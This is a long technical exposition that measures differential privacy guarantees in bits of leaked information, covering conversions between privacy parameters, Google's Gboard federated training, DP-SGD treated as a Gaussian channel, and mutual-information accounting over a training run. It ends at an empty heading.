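An algorithm that publishes one patient's radiograph with probability δ and otherwise prints nothing is what information theorists call an erasure channel. It satisfies (0, δ)-differential privacy, since changing the radiograph changes the probability of any set of outputs by at most δ. Cuff and Yu use this channel to show that the information leaked at a fixed δ can grow with the number of values a record can take. If the record has N equally likely values, the output carries δ log₂ N bits of information about it. That is δ bits for a yes/no record, but 8 bits at δ = 10⁻⁶ for a one-megabyte image whose eight million bits are independent fair coin tosses. If the record can be any real number, the information has no upper limit.

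The parameter δ limits how often the guarantee fails but not how much a failure reveals. So no formula in ε and δ alone can limit the number of bits revealed when the data are unrestricted, however small δ is. zCDP excludes the erasure channel, which publishes a patient's radiograph with probability δ and otherwise publishes nothing. The probability of publishing a particular radiograph x is δ if x is the patient's image and 0 otherwise, which makes the Rényi divergence infinite.

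This matters less if the trainer will disclose more than the pair. A run with Gaussian noise has a finite ρ, from which Bun and Steinke derive an (ε, δ) guarantee for every δ at once:

$$\varepsilon = \rho + 2\sqrt{\rho\ln(1/\delta)}.$$

It is tempting to run this formula backwards from a published pair. For ε = 8 and δ = 10⁻⁵ it gives ρ = 1.05, or 1.5 bits. That would be a mistake, because the formula gives a ρ that is small enough to guarantee the pair, and a larger ρ may guarantee it too. Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023), in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, state the exact relation for a single release with Gaussian noise:

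$$\delta = \bar\Phi\!\left(\frac{\varepsilon-\rho}{\sqrt{2\rho}}\right) - e^{\varepsilon}\,\bar\Phi\!\left(\frac{\varepsilon+\rho}{\sqrt{2\rho}}\right),$$

where Φ̄(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds z. Solving it for the same pair gives ρ ≈ 1.39, or 2.0 bits. Someone who assumed the simple formula would understate the limit by a quarter. Asking the trainer for ρ, μ or the noise settings avoids the problem.

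If the secret has few possible values, the pair is enough. Steinke and colleagues work out the case of yes/no inputs in an appendix. Their proof rests on the fact that any (ε, δ)-private algorithm with a yes/no input behaves like some processing of a simpler one. With probability δ, the simpler algorithm reveals the input and announces that it has done so. Otherwise, it gives a randomised response with parameter ε. By the data processing inequality, the leakage is at most that of the simpler algorithm. If yes and no are equally likely beforehand, this is δ times one bit plus (1 − δ) times the capacity of randomised response, and hence at most

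$$\delta\ln 2 + (1-\delta)\,\frac{\varepsilon^2}{8}\ \text{nats}.$$

At ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the exact form gives 0.160 bits, the same to three decimal places as without δ. This improves on an earlier bound of e^ε − 1 + δ nats, which would allow 2.5 bits for a one-bit secret. The result suits a trainer who wants to hide whether a record is in the training set, which is a yes/no fact however large the record, but it doesn't help with the record's content.

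Cuff and Yu have a bound for records with any finite number of values, but it is useful only when ε and δ are both very small. It first folds ε into δ: an (ε, δ) guarantee implies a (0, δ′) guarantee with

$$\delta' = 1 - \frac{2(1-\delta)}{e^{\varepsilon}+1}.$$

The limit on the leakage is then 2h(δ′) + 2δ′ ln(N + 1) nats, where h is the entropy of a yes/no variable with probability δ′ and N is the number of values. At ε = 1 and negligible δ, δ′ is 0.462 and the limit for a yes/no record is about 3.5 bits, which is worthless because such a record holds at most 1 bit. The formula is meant for showing that the leakage vanishes as ε and δ shrink to zero with N fixed.

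### From bits back to differential privacy

To see what a limit in bits implies about differential privacy, suppose the per-record leakage is at most κ nats for every distribution of the data. Take two neighbouring datasets D and D′, flip a coin to choose which one the algorithm uses, and observe only whether the output falls in some set S. By the data processing inequality, this yes/no observation carries at most κ nats about the coin flip, whatever the coin's bias.

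Let t be the difference between the probabilities of S under D and under D′. Cuff and Yu show that, of all yes/no channels with the same difference t, the binary symmetric channel has the smallest capacity. Its flip probability is (1 − t)/2, and its capacity is at least t²/2 nats. So t²/2 ≤ κ, and the algorithm satisfies

$$(0,\sqrt{2\kappa})\text{-differential privacy}.$$

This guarantee is weak unless κ is tiny. A limit of 0.01 bits gives δ = 0.12, and reaching δ = 10⁻⁵ this way requires a limit of 5 × 10⁻¹¹ nats. Using the exact capacity instead of t²/2 tightens the result a little, but a limit of one bit or more still gives no guarantee, because publishing a yes/no record outright would satisfy it.

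Converting a privacy guarantee to bits and back shows what the conversion discards. At ε = 0.1, the divergence bound gives 0.0050 nats, which converts back to (0, 0.1)-differential privacy. This allows the probability of any set of outputs to change by up to 0.1, twice the 0.05 allowed by the original guarantee. Using the sharper limit of 0.00125 nats brings the figure back to 0.05, so almost nothing is lost in this respect. However, the cap on the privacy loss of each single output is lost. Under a limit of 0.00125 nats, an algorithm could publish a yes/no record outright about once in 550 runs, which ε = 0.1 forbids. At ε = 1, the divergence bound converts back to a δ of 0.88, although the true change in probability is at most 0.46, and at ε = 8 it gives no guarantee at all. A trainer who publishes a figure in bits should also publish the original parameters.

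These conversions in both directions prove Cuff and Yu's result that a limit on leakage is weaker than ε-differential privacy and stronger than (ε, δ)-differential privacy. In their sense, one kind of privacy is stronger than another if any level of the second can be guaranteed by choosing a suitable level of the first. The limit on leakage and (ε, δ)-differential privacy are equivalent if either the records or the outputs have finitely many possible values. This equivalence concerns what happens as the parameters approach zero, so it offers little help in converting the values that trainers use.

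### Google's keyboard models

Gboard, Google's keyboard for Android phones, uses language models to correct typing and suggest the next word. Google trains these models on data from users' devices, and in 2026 it changed how it does this training. Google Research announced the change on October 2 in *Toward provably private learning from federated data*, and Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026) give the figures in a paper of the same title.

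In the older system, phones computed updates to the model whenever they were charging and on WiFi. In the new one, they encrypt their training data and upload it once. Only programs that Google has listed in a public log can decrypt the data, and they run inside hardware that isolates them from the rest of the server. Because all the uploads arrive before training starts, the program can spread each device's appearances evenly over the run. For an English model trained for 5,000 rounds, a device could appear up to eight times in the old system, with as few as 561 rounds between appearances. In the new system it appears at most three times, at least 1,822 rounds apart. Each device therefore has less influence on the model, so the same noise gives a smaller ρ. To reach ρ = 0.232, the old system would have needed a noise multiplier of 9.54, while the new one needs 5.16.

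Google compared the resulting models in a live experiment with 3.5 million devices in each group. The best model from the new system had ρ = 0.215, and the production model had ρ = 0.641. Typing speed and the share of words that users modified stayed about the same. Daly and colleagues calculated the 0.641 figure as if the production model had used the same training mechanism.

One multiplication converts these to bits. The limit on per-record leakage fell from 0.92 to 0.31 bits. It covers a device's combined contributions and holds on average against someone who knows every other device's data and sees the released models.

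The same change looks smaller in terms of ε. At δ = 10⁻¹⁰, Bun and Steinke's formula turns the two values of ρ into ε = 8.3 and ε = 4.7, because ε grows roughly with the square root of ρ. If 8.3 were treated as a pure ε, the divergence bound would allow 12 bits, 13 times the limit that ρ gives. Google Research's *Advances in private training for production on-device language models* (2024) reports the privacy guarantees of earlier Gboard models as pairs of ε and δ, with ε from 0.994 to 13.69 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰. Without ρ or the noise settings, those pairs give no limit in bits on what the models reveal about someone's typing.

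The limit of 0.31 bits applies to one device. Daly and colleagues count how many rounds each device takes part in and do not state whether neighbouring datasets differ by removing a device or by replacing its data, but ρ nats is a valid limit in both cases. An earlier description of Google's approach, *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (2023), defines the guarantee by adding or removing all the training examples of one user. The two definitions cover the same data for people who type on a single phone. Someone who also uses a tablet counts as two devices, and the limit for both together can be four times as large, or 1.2 bits.

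## One DP-SGD step as a Gaussian channel

Google calculated ρ for its keyboard models from the amount of noise and a schedule of when each device took part in training. For a model trained with DP-SGD, the calculation starts with a single training step. That step is a Gaussian channel for any one record in the batch, and the channel's capacity has an upper limit that depends only on the noise multiplier σ.

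### The algorithm

A neural network has d weights, the numbers that training adjusts to reduce a loss, which measures how badly the network does on the training records. The gradient of the loss for one record is a vector of d numbers, one per weight, that points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Ordinary stochastic gradient descent draws a random batch of records, averages their gradients and subtracts a small multiple of the average from the weights. A single gradient can be arbitrarily long, so one record can move the weights by any amount.

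DP-SGD limits that amount and covers it with noise. With n records, current weights θ and a learning rate η that sets the size of the move, one step runs as follows:

1. Sample: put each record into the batch with probability q, independently of the others.
2. Compute the gradient gⱼ of the loss for each record j in the batch, at the current weights.
3. Clip: shorten any gradient that is longer than the clipping norm C, so that ḡⱼ = gⱼ · min(1, C/‖gⱼ‖), where ‖gⱼ‖ is the gradient's length.
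4. Sum the clipped gradients and add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to each of the d coordinates.
5. Update: divide the noisy sum by the expected batch size qn, multiply by η and subtract the result from θ.

With a clipping threshold of C = 1, a gradient of (3, 4) has length 5 and becomes (0.6, 0.8), while a gradient of length 0.5 passes unchanged. *Considerations on the Theory of Training Models with Differential Privacy* (2023) calls the difference between the clipped and the original gradient "clipping noise". Because of clipping noise and the added Gaussian noise, training settles near a good set of weights but does not keep getting closer to it.

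*Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (2026) uses the name "subsampled Gaussian mechanism" for everything up to the noisy sum. Some versions of DP-SGD divide that sum by the actual batch size, which changes the analysis.

### From a training step to a channel

Suppose record i is in the batch. The informed adversary knows every other record, the weights before the step and which records are in the batch. The adversary sees the new weights and can undo most of the step: subtract the old weights, reverse the scaling by η and qn, compute the other records' clipped gradients and subtract those too. What remains is ḡᵢ plus the noise. Dividing by C gives

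$$Y = s + \sigma\xi, \qquad s = \bar g_i/C, \qquad \|s\| \le 1,$$

where ξ is a list of d independent standard normal variables. Each operation is reversible for someone with this knowledge, so Y carries exactly as much information about record i as the new weights do.

The clipping norm C, the learning rate and the size of the training set no longer appear in the expression. Doubling C doubles both the signal and the noise, so their ratio stays the same. Bourne and Allison use this to compute leakage before training begins, from the sampling rates and noise multipliers, without trained weights or actual gradients.

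The record affects Y only through s, so the question is how much information a signal of length at most 1 can carry through Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ.

### Capacity with one weight

We start with a model that has a single weight, so s and Y are numbers. Let the signal's power P be the average of s², and let N = σ² be the variance of the noise.

The continuous counterpart of entropy is differential entropy, h(Y) = −∫ f(y) ln f(y) dy, where f is the probability density of Y. It can be negative, so it cannot be read as a number of yes-or-no questions, as ordinary entropy can. The difference h(Y) − h(Y|s) still equals the mutual information between s and Y when both terms are finite, and the noise ensures that they are.

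Once s is known, only the noise is uncertain, and a normal variable with variance N has differential entropy ½ ln(2πeN). The variance of Y is at most P + N. Of all distributions with a given variance, the normal has the largest differential entropy, so h(Y) is at most ½ ln(2πe(P + N)). Subtracting gives

$$I(s;Y) \le \tfrac12\ln(2\pi e(P+N)) - \tfrac12\ln(2\pi eN) = \tfrac12\ln\!\left(1+\frac{P}{N}\right)\ \text{nats}.$$

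A normally distributed signal with mean 0 and variance P reaches this limit, so the limit is the capacity of a Gaussian channel with average signal power at most P. *Constructing Privacy Channels from Information Channels* applies the formula, with P = T², to a published number between −T and T.

Clipping keeps s between −1 and 1, so P is at most 1. The limit on mutual information is then ½ log₂(1 + 1/σ²) bits, which is 0.5 bits for σ = 1 and 1.16 bits for σ = 0.5.

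### Why the number of weights does not matter

With d weights, the step is d Gaussian channels side by side, and they share one budget, because the squares of the d coordinates of s add up to at most 1. If coordinate j has average power Pⱼ, the same argument gives

$$I(s;Y) \le \sum_{j=1}^{d}\tfrac12\ln\!\left(1+\frac{P_j}{\sigma^2}\right), \qquad \sum_{j=1}^{d} P_j \le 1.$$

The logarithm flattens as its argument grows, so a second helping of power in one coordinate adds less than the same power in an unused one. The sum is therefore largest when every coordinate has power 1/d:

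$$I(s;Y) \le \frac d2\ln\!\left(1+\frac{1}{d\sigma^2}\right) \le \frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\ \text{nats}.$$

The last step uses ln(1 + x) ≤ x. The middle expression rises with d and approaches 1/(2σ²).

| Number of weights | Limit for σ = 1 (bits) | Limit for σ = 0.5 (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 1.161 |
| 2 | 0.585 | 1.585 |
| 10 | 0.688 | 2.427 |
| 100 | 0.718 | 2.829 |
| Any number | 0.721 | 2.885 |

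A larger model gives the observer more numbers to read, but the maximum length of a record's contribution doesn't depend on the number of weights, and the noise affects every weight. With a million weights and σ = 1, the noise vector is about 1,000 times as long as the longest possible contribution from one record. The limit on information per step is therefore practically the same for a model with a billion weights as for one with a hundred.

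The limit also equals the ρ of a single step under add-or-remove neighbours, because removing the record shifts the noisy sum by at most C and the noise has standard deviation σC. The same limit applies when one record is swapped for another, even though converting ρ to replacement neighbours would make it four times larger.

By contrast, the "Bayes' capacity" of the DP-SGD noise step grows with the number of weights. *Comparing privacy notions for protection against reconstruction attacks in machine learning* (2025) derives this capacity, which is the factor by which an attacker's chance of guessing the secret in one try increases. It can be large even when the mutual information is below one bit, because an attacker's chance can rise by a huge factor and still be tiny if it started out much smaller.

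### Clipping limits every signal, not just the average

The one-weight capacity assumes a normally distributed signal, which can exceed any fixed bound. Clipping keeps |s| at or below 1, so the true capacity is lower. For σ = 1, the most informative signal is −1 or 1 with equal probability and carries 0.486 bits instead of 0.5. For σ = 0.5, the best signal also takes the value 0 about one time in seven and carries 0.94 bits instead of 1.16.

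This gap closes as the number of weights grows. The reason comes from the identity behind the conversion of add-or-remove guarantees into bits. Let Q be the distribution of pure noise, which is what the observer sees if the record is absent, and let P̄ be the distribution of Y averaged over the possible records. Then

$$I(s;Y) = \frac{\mathbb{E}\|s\|^2}{2\sigma^2} - D(\bar P\|Q).$$

Suppose the clipped gradient always has the full length C and points in a uniformly random direction, which clipping allows. The first term is then exactly 1/(2σ²). The second term is about 1/(4dσ⁴) nats when d is large, or 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ nats for a million weights and σ = 1. The limit of 0.72 bits is therefore almost exactly the capacity for a large model if there are records whose gradients point in so many directions, though real gradients may cover fewer.

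The capacity is much lower if the observer already knows the record and wants to learn only whether it was present. *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy-Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* shows that the problem then reduces to one dimension. The observer can compute the record's clipped gradient, and because the Gaussian noise has the same distribution in every direction, only the component of Y along that gradient matters. The record's presence shifts that component by at most 1. This channel has a capacity of 0.16 bits for σ = 1 and 0.49 bits for σ = 0.5, compared with 0.72 and 2.89 bits for the record's content.

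All these figures are averages over the noise, and individual outputs can reveal more. The information from one output y is the logarithm of the ratio between its probability density given the true signal and its overall density, and mutual information is the average of this quantity. Saeidian (2026), in *On the Information Leakage Envelope of the Gaussian Mechanism*, gives a formula for it when the secret is normally distributed and notes that it has no upper limit. For a large model and a gradient in a random direction, the information from one output is approximately normally distributed with mean 1/(2σ²) and standard deviation 1/σ, both in nats. At σ = 1 the mean is 0.72 bits, but about one step in 660 gives more than 5 bits. In about 31 per cent of steps the information is negative, so the output makes the true signal look less likely than before.

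### When the gradient is partly predictable

Gradients from real records do not point in uniformly random directions. If the observer knows the distribution of the data, they can predict part of the gradient, and the predictable part carries no information. The derivation already allows for this. The variance of Yⱼ is the variance of sⱼ plus σ², so power can be replaced by variance:

$$I(s;Y) \le \sum_{j=1}^{d}\tfrac12\ln\!\left(1+\frac{\mathrm{Var}(s_j)}{\sigma^2}\right) \le \frac{V}{2\sigma^2}, \qquad V = \mathbb{E}\|s-\mathbb{E}s\|^2.$$

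Here V measures how much the clipped gradient varies across the possible records, in units of C². It is at most 1.

Suppose every radiograph in a hospital's collection gives a clipped gradient of length C, and their mean vector has length 0.6C. Then V = 1 − 0.36 = 0.64, and the limit at σ = 1 falls from 0.72 to 0.46 bits. If the model fits the radiographs well and no gradient is longer than 0.3C, V is at most 0.09 and the limit is 0.065 bits.

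*Byzantine-Robust and Privacy-Preserving Framework for FedML* (Hashemi, Wang and colleagues, 2021) uses the first inequality to limit what a server's GPUs can learn about each client's gradient. Many clients send gradients to the server, where isolated hardware adds Gaussian noise to each one before passing it to ordinary GPUs that look for malicious outliers. The scheme has no clipping step, so the bound depends on how much the clients' gradients vary.

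Wang, Gao and Calmon (2021), in *Generalization Bounds for Noisy Iterative Algorithms Using Properties of Additive Noise Channels*, reach a similar result while studying generalisation, meaning how much worse a model does on new data than on its training data. They compare the gradients of two independently drawn records. The squared distance between these gradients is on average twice the variance, so this method gives V/σ², twice the limit above. Because their bounds depend on the data, they can tell apart networks that learn and networks that memorise. A network trained on correct labels gets a lower bound than one trained on corrupted labels, even when both fit their training data perfectly.

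That dependence is a weakness in a privacy guarantee. V changes as the weights change, averages over records, and describes one assumed data distribution. A patient with a rare condition may have a gradient far from the average, and that patient's record then reveals more than V suggests. The variance refinement helps explain why leakage may be well below the limit of 1/(2σ²), but only that limit holds for every distribution.

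### When the secret is the whole batch

An observer who doesn't know the other records faces a different channel. Now the signal is the sum of all B clipped gradients in the batch, which can be up to B times as long as one of them. Its power can be B² times as large, and the limit becomes

$$I(\text{batch};Y) \le \frac d2\ln\!\left(1+\frac{B^2}{d\sigma^2}\right) \le \frac{B^2}{2\sigma^2}\ \text{nats}.$$

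For a batch of 1,000 records with σ = 1, the right-hand side is 500,000 nats, or about 721,000 bits. The number of weights matters again, because the signal is strong enough to carry information in many coordinates. The middle expression gives 10 bits for a model with one weight and 500,000 bits for a model with a million.

The factor B² requires all the gradients to point the same way, in a direction that the observer cannot predict. A batch of 1,000 copies of one unknown record would do this. If the records are independent, the variances of their gradients add, so the variance of the sum is at most B. The limit is then B/(2σ²), which is 721 bits for the whole batch, or 0.72 bits per record.

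Noise that leaves only 0.72 bits of information about one record can thus leave hundreds of bits about a batch, which is why DP-SGD can train a model.

### A capacity bound for federated learning

Tan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Data Reconstruction Attacks in Federated Learning*, choose the whole batch as the secret. In federated learning, clients such as phones or hospitals train on their own data and send only updated weights to a server. Tan and colleagues want to limit how well the server can reconstruct a client's data from these updates. They treat each update as a Gaussian channel and first derive the variance bound, with a sum over the independent directions in which the update varies. From it they obtain a limit for clients that clip gradients to length S and add noise of variance v:

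$$\text{capacity} \le \frac{B S^2}{v}\ \text{nats per step}.$$

In terms of the noise multiplier σ, this is B/σ². With B = 64 and σ = 0.8, one of the settings in their experiments, it is 100 nats.

The constant is twice as large as it needs to be. Their variance bound has a factor of ½ in front of the logarithm, but the proof of the clipped version drops it. Keeping it gives B/(2σ²), or 50 nats in the example. The bound is still valid, but the extra factor of two affects their experiments. They chose DP-SGD's noise so that its capacity under this formula matched the capacities of their own methods, which keep the ½. DP-SGD therefore ran with twice the noise variance that an equal limit would have required.

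The assumption of independence is more serious. The proof takes the covariance of a batch's average gradient to be 1/B times that of a single gradient, which holds if the records in the batch are independent. A client's records often aren't, because one person's messages resemble each other and one hospital's images may include several per patient. If the gradients in a batch have an average pairwise correlation r, the variance of their sum is 1 + (B − 1)r times what it would be under independence, and the correct limit grows by the same factor. The spare factor of 2 covers this increase only while (B − 1)r is at most 1, which for B = 64 means an average correlation of at most 1.6 per cent. With r = 0.1 the limit is 365 nats instead of 50, and with 64 copies of one record it is 3,200 nats, 32 times the published bound.

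Tan and colleagues also state their bound in terms of differential privacy, as Bε²/(2 ln(1.25/δ)), by substituting a textbook formula for the noise that is enough to guarantee a given ε and δ. They call this the capacity of (ε, δ)-differential privacy, but it applies only to Gaussian noise at least as large as the formula prescribes. Other algorithms with the same ε and δ can reveal far more, such as the one that occasionally publishes a record outright. Even Gaussian noise can exceed the bound, because less noise than the formula prescribes can satisfy the same guarantee. For ε = 0.1, δ = 10⁻⁵ and a batch of one, the formula prescribes a noise multiplier of 48.4, and the bound is 0.00043 nats. A multiplier of about 30.8 satisfies the same guarantee by the exact relation between ρ, ε and δ, and its limit is 1/(2σ²) = 0.00053 nats. The first form of the bound avoids this problem because it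 is stated in terms of the noise itself.

Tan and colleagues conclude from the factor B that a smaller batch makes DP-SGD better at resisting reconstruction, and they report a supporting experiment. Keeping the noise multiplier at 1.3, they reconstructed a single image from the gradient of a batch of CIFAR-10 photographs and measured its distance from the average of the client's images. The distance shrank as the batch grew, as the channel for the whole batch predicts, since the noise stays fixed while the combined signal grows. But the attack targeted an average over many images, and a good estimate of an average can reveal very little about any one of them. For a single record in the batch, with the others known, the limit is 1/(2σ²) nats whatever the batch size. With σ fixed, batch size affects that record's limit only by changing the probability that the record is in the batch.

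## Adding up the leakage of a whole training run

One DP-SGD step with σ = 1 reveals at most 0.5 nats about a record in its batch. But training takes thousands of steps, and each one gives the observer new evidence about the same records. *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (Steinke, 2022) gives an example of how small disclosures combine. An employer regularly receives a count of staff who are getting prenatal care. No single count identifies anyone, but if the count rises on the day a new employee starts, the employer can guess that the new employee is getting prenatal care.

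A run on 100,000 records with a sampling rate of q = 0.01, a noise multiplier of σ = 1 and 10,000 steps has an average batch size of 1,000 and uses each record in 100 batches on average. *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* (2025) notes that the guarantee of DP-SGD depends on the sampling rate, the number of steps and the noise. The number of records affects it only through the sampling rate.

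### Why leakage adds across steps

Let Y₁ to Y_T be the weights after each of T steps. Applying the chain rule for mutual information one step at a time gives

$$I(X_i;Y_1,\dots,Y_T\mid X_{-i}) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} I(X_i;Y_t\mid X_{-i},Y_1,\dots,Y_{t-1}).$$

This is an exact equality. Term t is the information about the record that step t adds for an observer who already has the weights from every earlier step. That observer knows the current weights, so the only unknown in the record's gradient is the record itself. The step's noise is independent of everything before it, so the term is the information that passes through one Gaussian channel. The earlier steps change what the observer believes about the record, but the channel's capacity is an upper limit for every prior belief. Each term is therefore at most 1/(2σ²) nats, and the whole run of T steps reveals at most T/(2σ²) nats.

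The sum leaves out the initial weights, which is correct only if they carry no information about the record. If a hospital fine-tunes a model that it had already trained on the same patients' records without noise, the leakage from the earlier training must be added to the sum and may have no limit.

Cuff and Yu prove two versions of this result. One covers outputs computed independently from the same data. DP-SGD needs the other, because each gradient depends on weights that earlier noise has changed. In that version, the leakage limits still add if each release meets its limit for an observer who has all the previous releases.

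The sum can overstate the total leakage. Suppose someone gives two independent randomised responses to the same yes/no question, each at ε = 1. Each answer carries 0.160 bits, but the pair carries 0.287 bits instead of 0.320, because the second answer partly repeats the first. For ten answers the sum is 1.6 bits, although the secret contains only one bit.

### Reused noise

The one-time pad shows why each release needs fresh noise. In Cuff and Yu's example, the first release Y₁ is an encrypted record and the second release Y₂ is its key, which is the same noise used in Y₁. If the record X has N equally likely values, then I(X;Y₁) = 0 and I(X;Y₂) = 0, but I(X;Y₂|Y₁) = log N. The two releases together reveal the whole record, even though their separate leakages add up to zero.

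DP-SGD can fail in the same way. Suppose a faulty program restarts its random number generator from the same seed and adds the same noise vector at two steps. An observer can cancel the noise by subtracting one noisy gradient sum from the other. An informed adversary can then subtract the other records' gradients too. If the target was in only one of the two batches, this leaves the target's exact clipped gradient, whatever the value of σ.

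Cuff and Yu point out that carefully designed correlations in the noise can give better privacy over many queries than fresh noise for each query. The accounting then has to treat the releases jointly, because the limit for each step in isolation is no longer meaningful.

### Why sampling cuts leakage by q² and not by q

If every record entered every batch, the example run would have a limit of 10,000 × 0.5 = 5,000 nats, or about 7,200 bits. That limit is far too high to protect most records.

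With q = 0.01, a record takes part in only about one step in a hundred, and the limit can be lowered a hundredfold to 50 nats. KL divergence is convex, so mixing a distribution with pure noise in the proportions q and 1 − q multiplies its divergence from pure noise by at most q. This gives a limit of q/(2σ²) nats per step.

Fifty nats is the right limit for an observer who can see which batches contained the record. For that observer, each step is like an erasure channel that delivers nothing 99 times in 100 and up to 0.5 nats otherwise. The limit would be the same if the trainer split the data into 100 fixed, publicly known batches and went through them 100 times, because each record would be used exactly 100 times.

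DP-SGD normally keeps batch membership secret, and this secrecy reduces leakage much more than the lower participation does. *Composition Theorems for f-Differential Privacy* (Fernandes, McIver and Sadeghi, 2025) models private algorithms as information channels and likewise treats hidden and visible random choices as different operations.

A record is hardest to hide when its clipped gradient has the full length C. The component of a step's output along that gradient, in units of C, follows N(1, σ²) if the record is in the batch and N(0, σ²) if it isn't. Let L(y) be the ratio of the first density to the second at y. If the record is in the dataset but the observer doesn't know whether this batch included it, the density of y is 1 + q(L(y) − 1) times the density for a dataset without the record.

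Suppose an output is 10 times as likely with the record in the batch as without it. For an observer who knew that the record was either in this batch or absent from the dataset, the output would be evidence by a factor of 10 that the dataset contains the record. If q = 0.01 and the observer can't see which records are in the batch, the factor is only 1.09. Most outputs that look like they contain the record's gradient come from noise, because the record is so rarely in the batch.

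When the ratio of two densities stays close to 1, the KL divergence is about half the average squared deviation of the ratio from 1. Here the deviation is q(L − 1), and squaring it produces the factor q². The average is over pure noise, for which L has mean 1 and L² has mean e^(1/σ²). Hence, for small q,

$$D \approx \frac{q^2}{2}\left(e^{1/\sigma^2}-1\right)\ \text{nats per step}.$$

For the example run this is 0.0000859 nats per step and 0.859 nats in total, or 1.24 bits.

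### A mutual-information accountant

An accountant is a procedure that adds up the privacy loss of many training steps. In their October 2026 paper, Bourne and Allison prove one for mutual information that needs no approximation:

$$I(X_i;Y_1,\dots,Y_T\mid X_{-i}) \le \sum_{t=1}^{T} D\Big((1-q)\,\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2)+q\,\mathcal N(1,\sigma^2)\;\Big\|\;\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2)\Big)\ \text{nats}.$$

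If q and σ change during training, each step uses its own values. The proof goes as follows:

1. Split the leakage over steps with the chain rule.
2. At each step, tell the observer which *other* records are in the batch. This cannot reduce the leakage, because the sampling doesn't depend on the target's content. The observer subtracts those records' gradients and is left with noise plus, with probability q, the target's clipped gradient.
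3. Compare this output with pure noise. The leakage is at most the average divergence from any fixed reference distribution, and pure noise is what the observer would see without the target.
4. Replace the target's gradient with the worst one that clipping allows. By an earlier result from work on Rényi accounting, the divergence for any clipped gradient is at most the one-dimensional divergence in the formula.

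Each term is a one-variable integral, which a computer evaluates almost instantly for a model of any size. If the schedule is constant, the whole run needs only one integral, which gives 0.0000838 nats per step in the example.

| Example run, 10,000 steps at σ = 1 | Limit (nats) | Limit (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Every record in every batch | 5,000 | 7,213 |
| q = 0.01, observer sees batch membership | 50 | 72 |
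| q = 0.01, batch membership hidden | 0.84 | 1.2 |

Bourne and Allison go on to turn this limit into a lower bound on the error of any attempt to reconstruct a record.

Real runs often break the theorem's conditions. The theorem requires Poisson sampling, in which each record enters each batch independently with probability q, so it does not cover programs that shuffle the data instead. It also requires that each record's gradient depend on no other record in the batch. Batch normalisation violates this because it rescales each record's signals using statistics of the whole batch. Bourne and Allison's networks use group normalisation instead.

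Trainers also tend to forget the runs they discarded. If a team tries five learning rates on the protected records, then trains a final model with the same schedule, an observer who sees all the results has evidence from six runs, which comes to 7.3 bits in the example. Bourne and Allison leave out the leakage from tuning in their own experiments, as does most published work, but they suggest either adding up the leakage of every run or tuning on data outside the protected set.

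### How the noise changes the picture

*Subsampling is not Magic* (2024) proves that, in the limit of many steps, DP-SGD with sampling rate q and noise multiplier σ behaves as if every record took part in every step with a noise multiplier of σ/q. It concludes that σ/q must be constant to reach a given ε and δ in a given number of steps. For the example run, σ/q is 100, so the leakage would be 10,000/(2 × 100²) = 0.5 nats. The accountant's figure is 0.84, so 10,000 steps are not yet close to the limit at this noise level.

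The table compares three ways of calculating the leakage for 10,000 steps at q = 0.01.

| σ | Accountant (bits) | Small-q formula (bits) | Noise σ/q, no sampling (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 19.5 | 38.7 | 2.9 |
| 1 | 1.21 | 1.24 | 0.72 |
| 2 | 0.204 | 0.205 | 0.180 |
| 5 | 0.029 | 0.029 | 0.029 |

For large σ, e^(1/σ²) − 1 is close to 1/σ², and all three methods agree. As σ falls below 1, the exponential grows much faster than 1/σ². Halving σ from 2 to 1 multiplies the leakage by 6, and halving it again multiplies it by 16. At σ = 0.5 the small-q formula is too high by a factor of two, because L is occasionally so large that even q(L − 1) is well above 1. The σ/q rule gives a seventh of the accountant's limit, which is a more dangerous error because it underestimates the leakage.

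The noise required for training shows the same change. *How Does Muon Work in Private Deep Learning?* (2026) reports that for σ above about 1 and many passes over the data, the required noise multiplier grows in proportion to q√T, which keeps q²T/(2σ²) constant. For σ below about 1, the required multiplier varies only slowly with the batch size, because a small change in σ has a large effect on the leakage.

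### How one run can have 1.2 bits and ε = 6

The example run has ε of about 6 at δ = 10⁻⁵. A central limit theorem gives a quick way to calculate this. Over many steps the total privacy loss is a sum of many small, nearly independent contributions, so its distribution approaches a normal one. *Deep Learning with Gaussian Differential Privacy* uses this to show that a DP-SGD run approximately satisfies μ-Gaussian differential privacy with

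$$\mu = q\sqrt{T\left(e^{1/\sigma^2}-1\right)}.$$

For the example, *Deep Learning with Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2019) therefore gives μ = 1.31. The KL divergence is μ²/2 = 0.859 nats, which equals the small-q formula summed over the run. Substituting ρ = 0.859 into the relation between ρ, ε and δ for a single Gaussian release gives ε = 6.0. The true value is slightly higher because the losses in a real run skew a little towards large values.

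The two numbers describe different features of one distribution. Steinke works out that the privacy loss from Gaussian noise is itself normally distributed, with mean ρ and variance 2ρ. In the example the mean is 0.86 nats and the standard deviation is 1.31. The limit in bits comes from the mean. The guarantee in ε and δ is a bound on the tail, and an ε of 6 lies almost four standard deviations above the mean. The loss exceeds it in about one run in 23,000. (δ is smaller than that probability, because the definition counts only part of each loss beyond ε.)

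Treating the ε of 6 as a pure guarantee would give a limit of 8.6 bits, seven times the accountant's limit. Pure ε also accumulates much faster. If k releases with Laplace noise each satisfy ε-differential privacy, together they satisfy kε-differential privacy, and Steinke shows that no smaller pure ε is possible in general. But the worst case occurs only when all k noise draws fall on the same side, which has probability 2⁻ᵏ. The accountant's limit in bits grows in proportion to the number of steps, while the ε of a long run grows more slowly. Doubling the example to 20,000 steps doubles the limit to 2.4 bits and raises ε from about 6 to about 9.

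The 1.2-bit figure is for the content of the record. If the observer already knows the content and wants to find out only whether the record was in the training set, the run reveals about a quarter of a bit.

Steinke warns that KL divergence is a poor definition of privacy because it is not sensitive enough to rare disasters. A limit low enough to exclude bad algorithms would also exclude good ones. This is a serious objection to a limit in bits for an unspecified algorithm. It is weaker for DP-SGD with a published schedule, because anyone can calculate the whole privacy loss distribution from q, σ and T and check how bad the rare outcomes are.

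### What other accountants track

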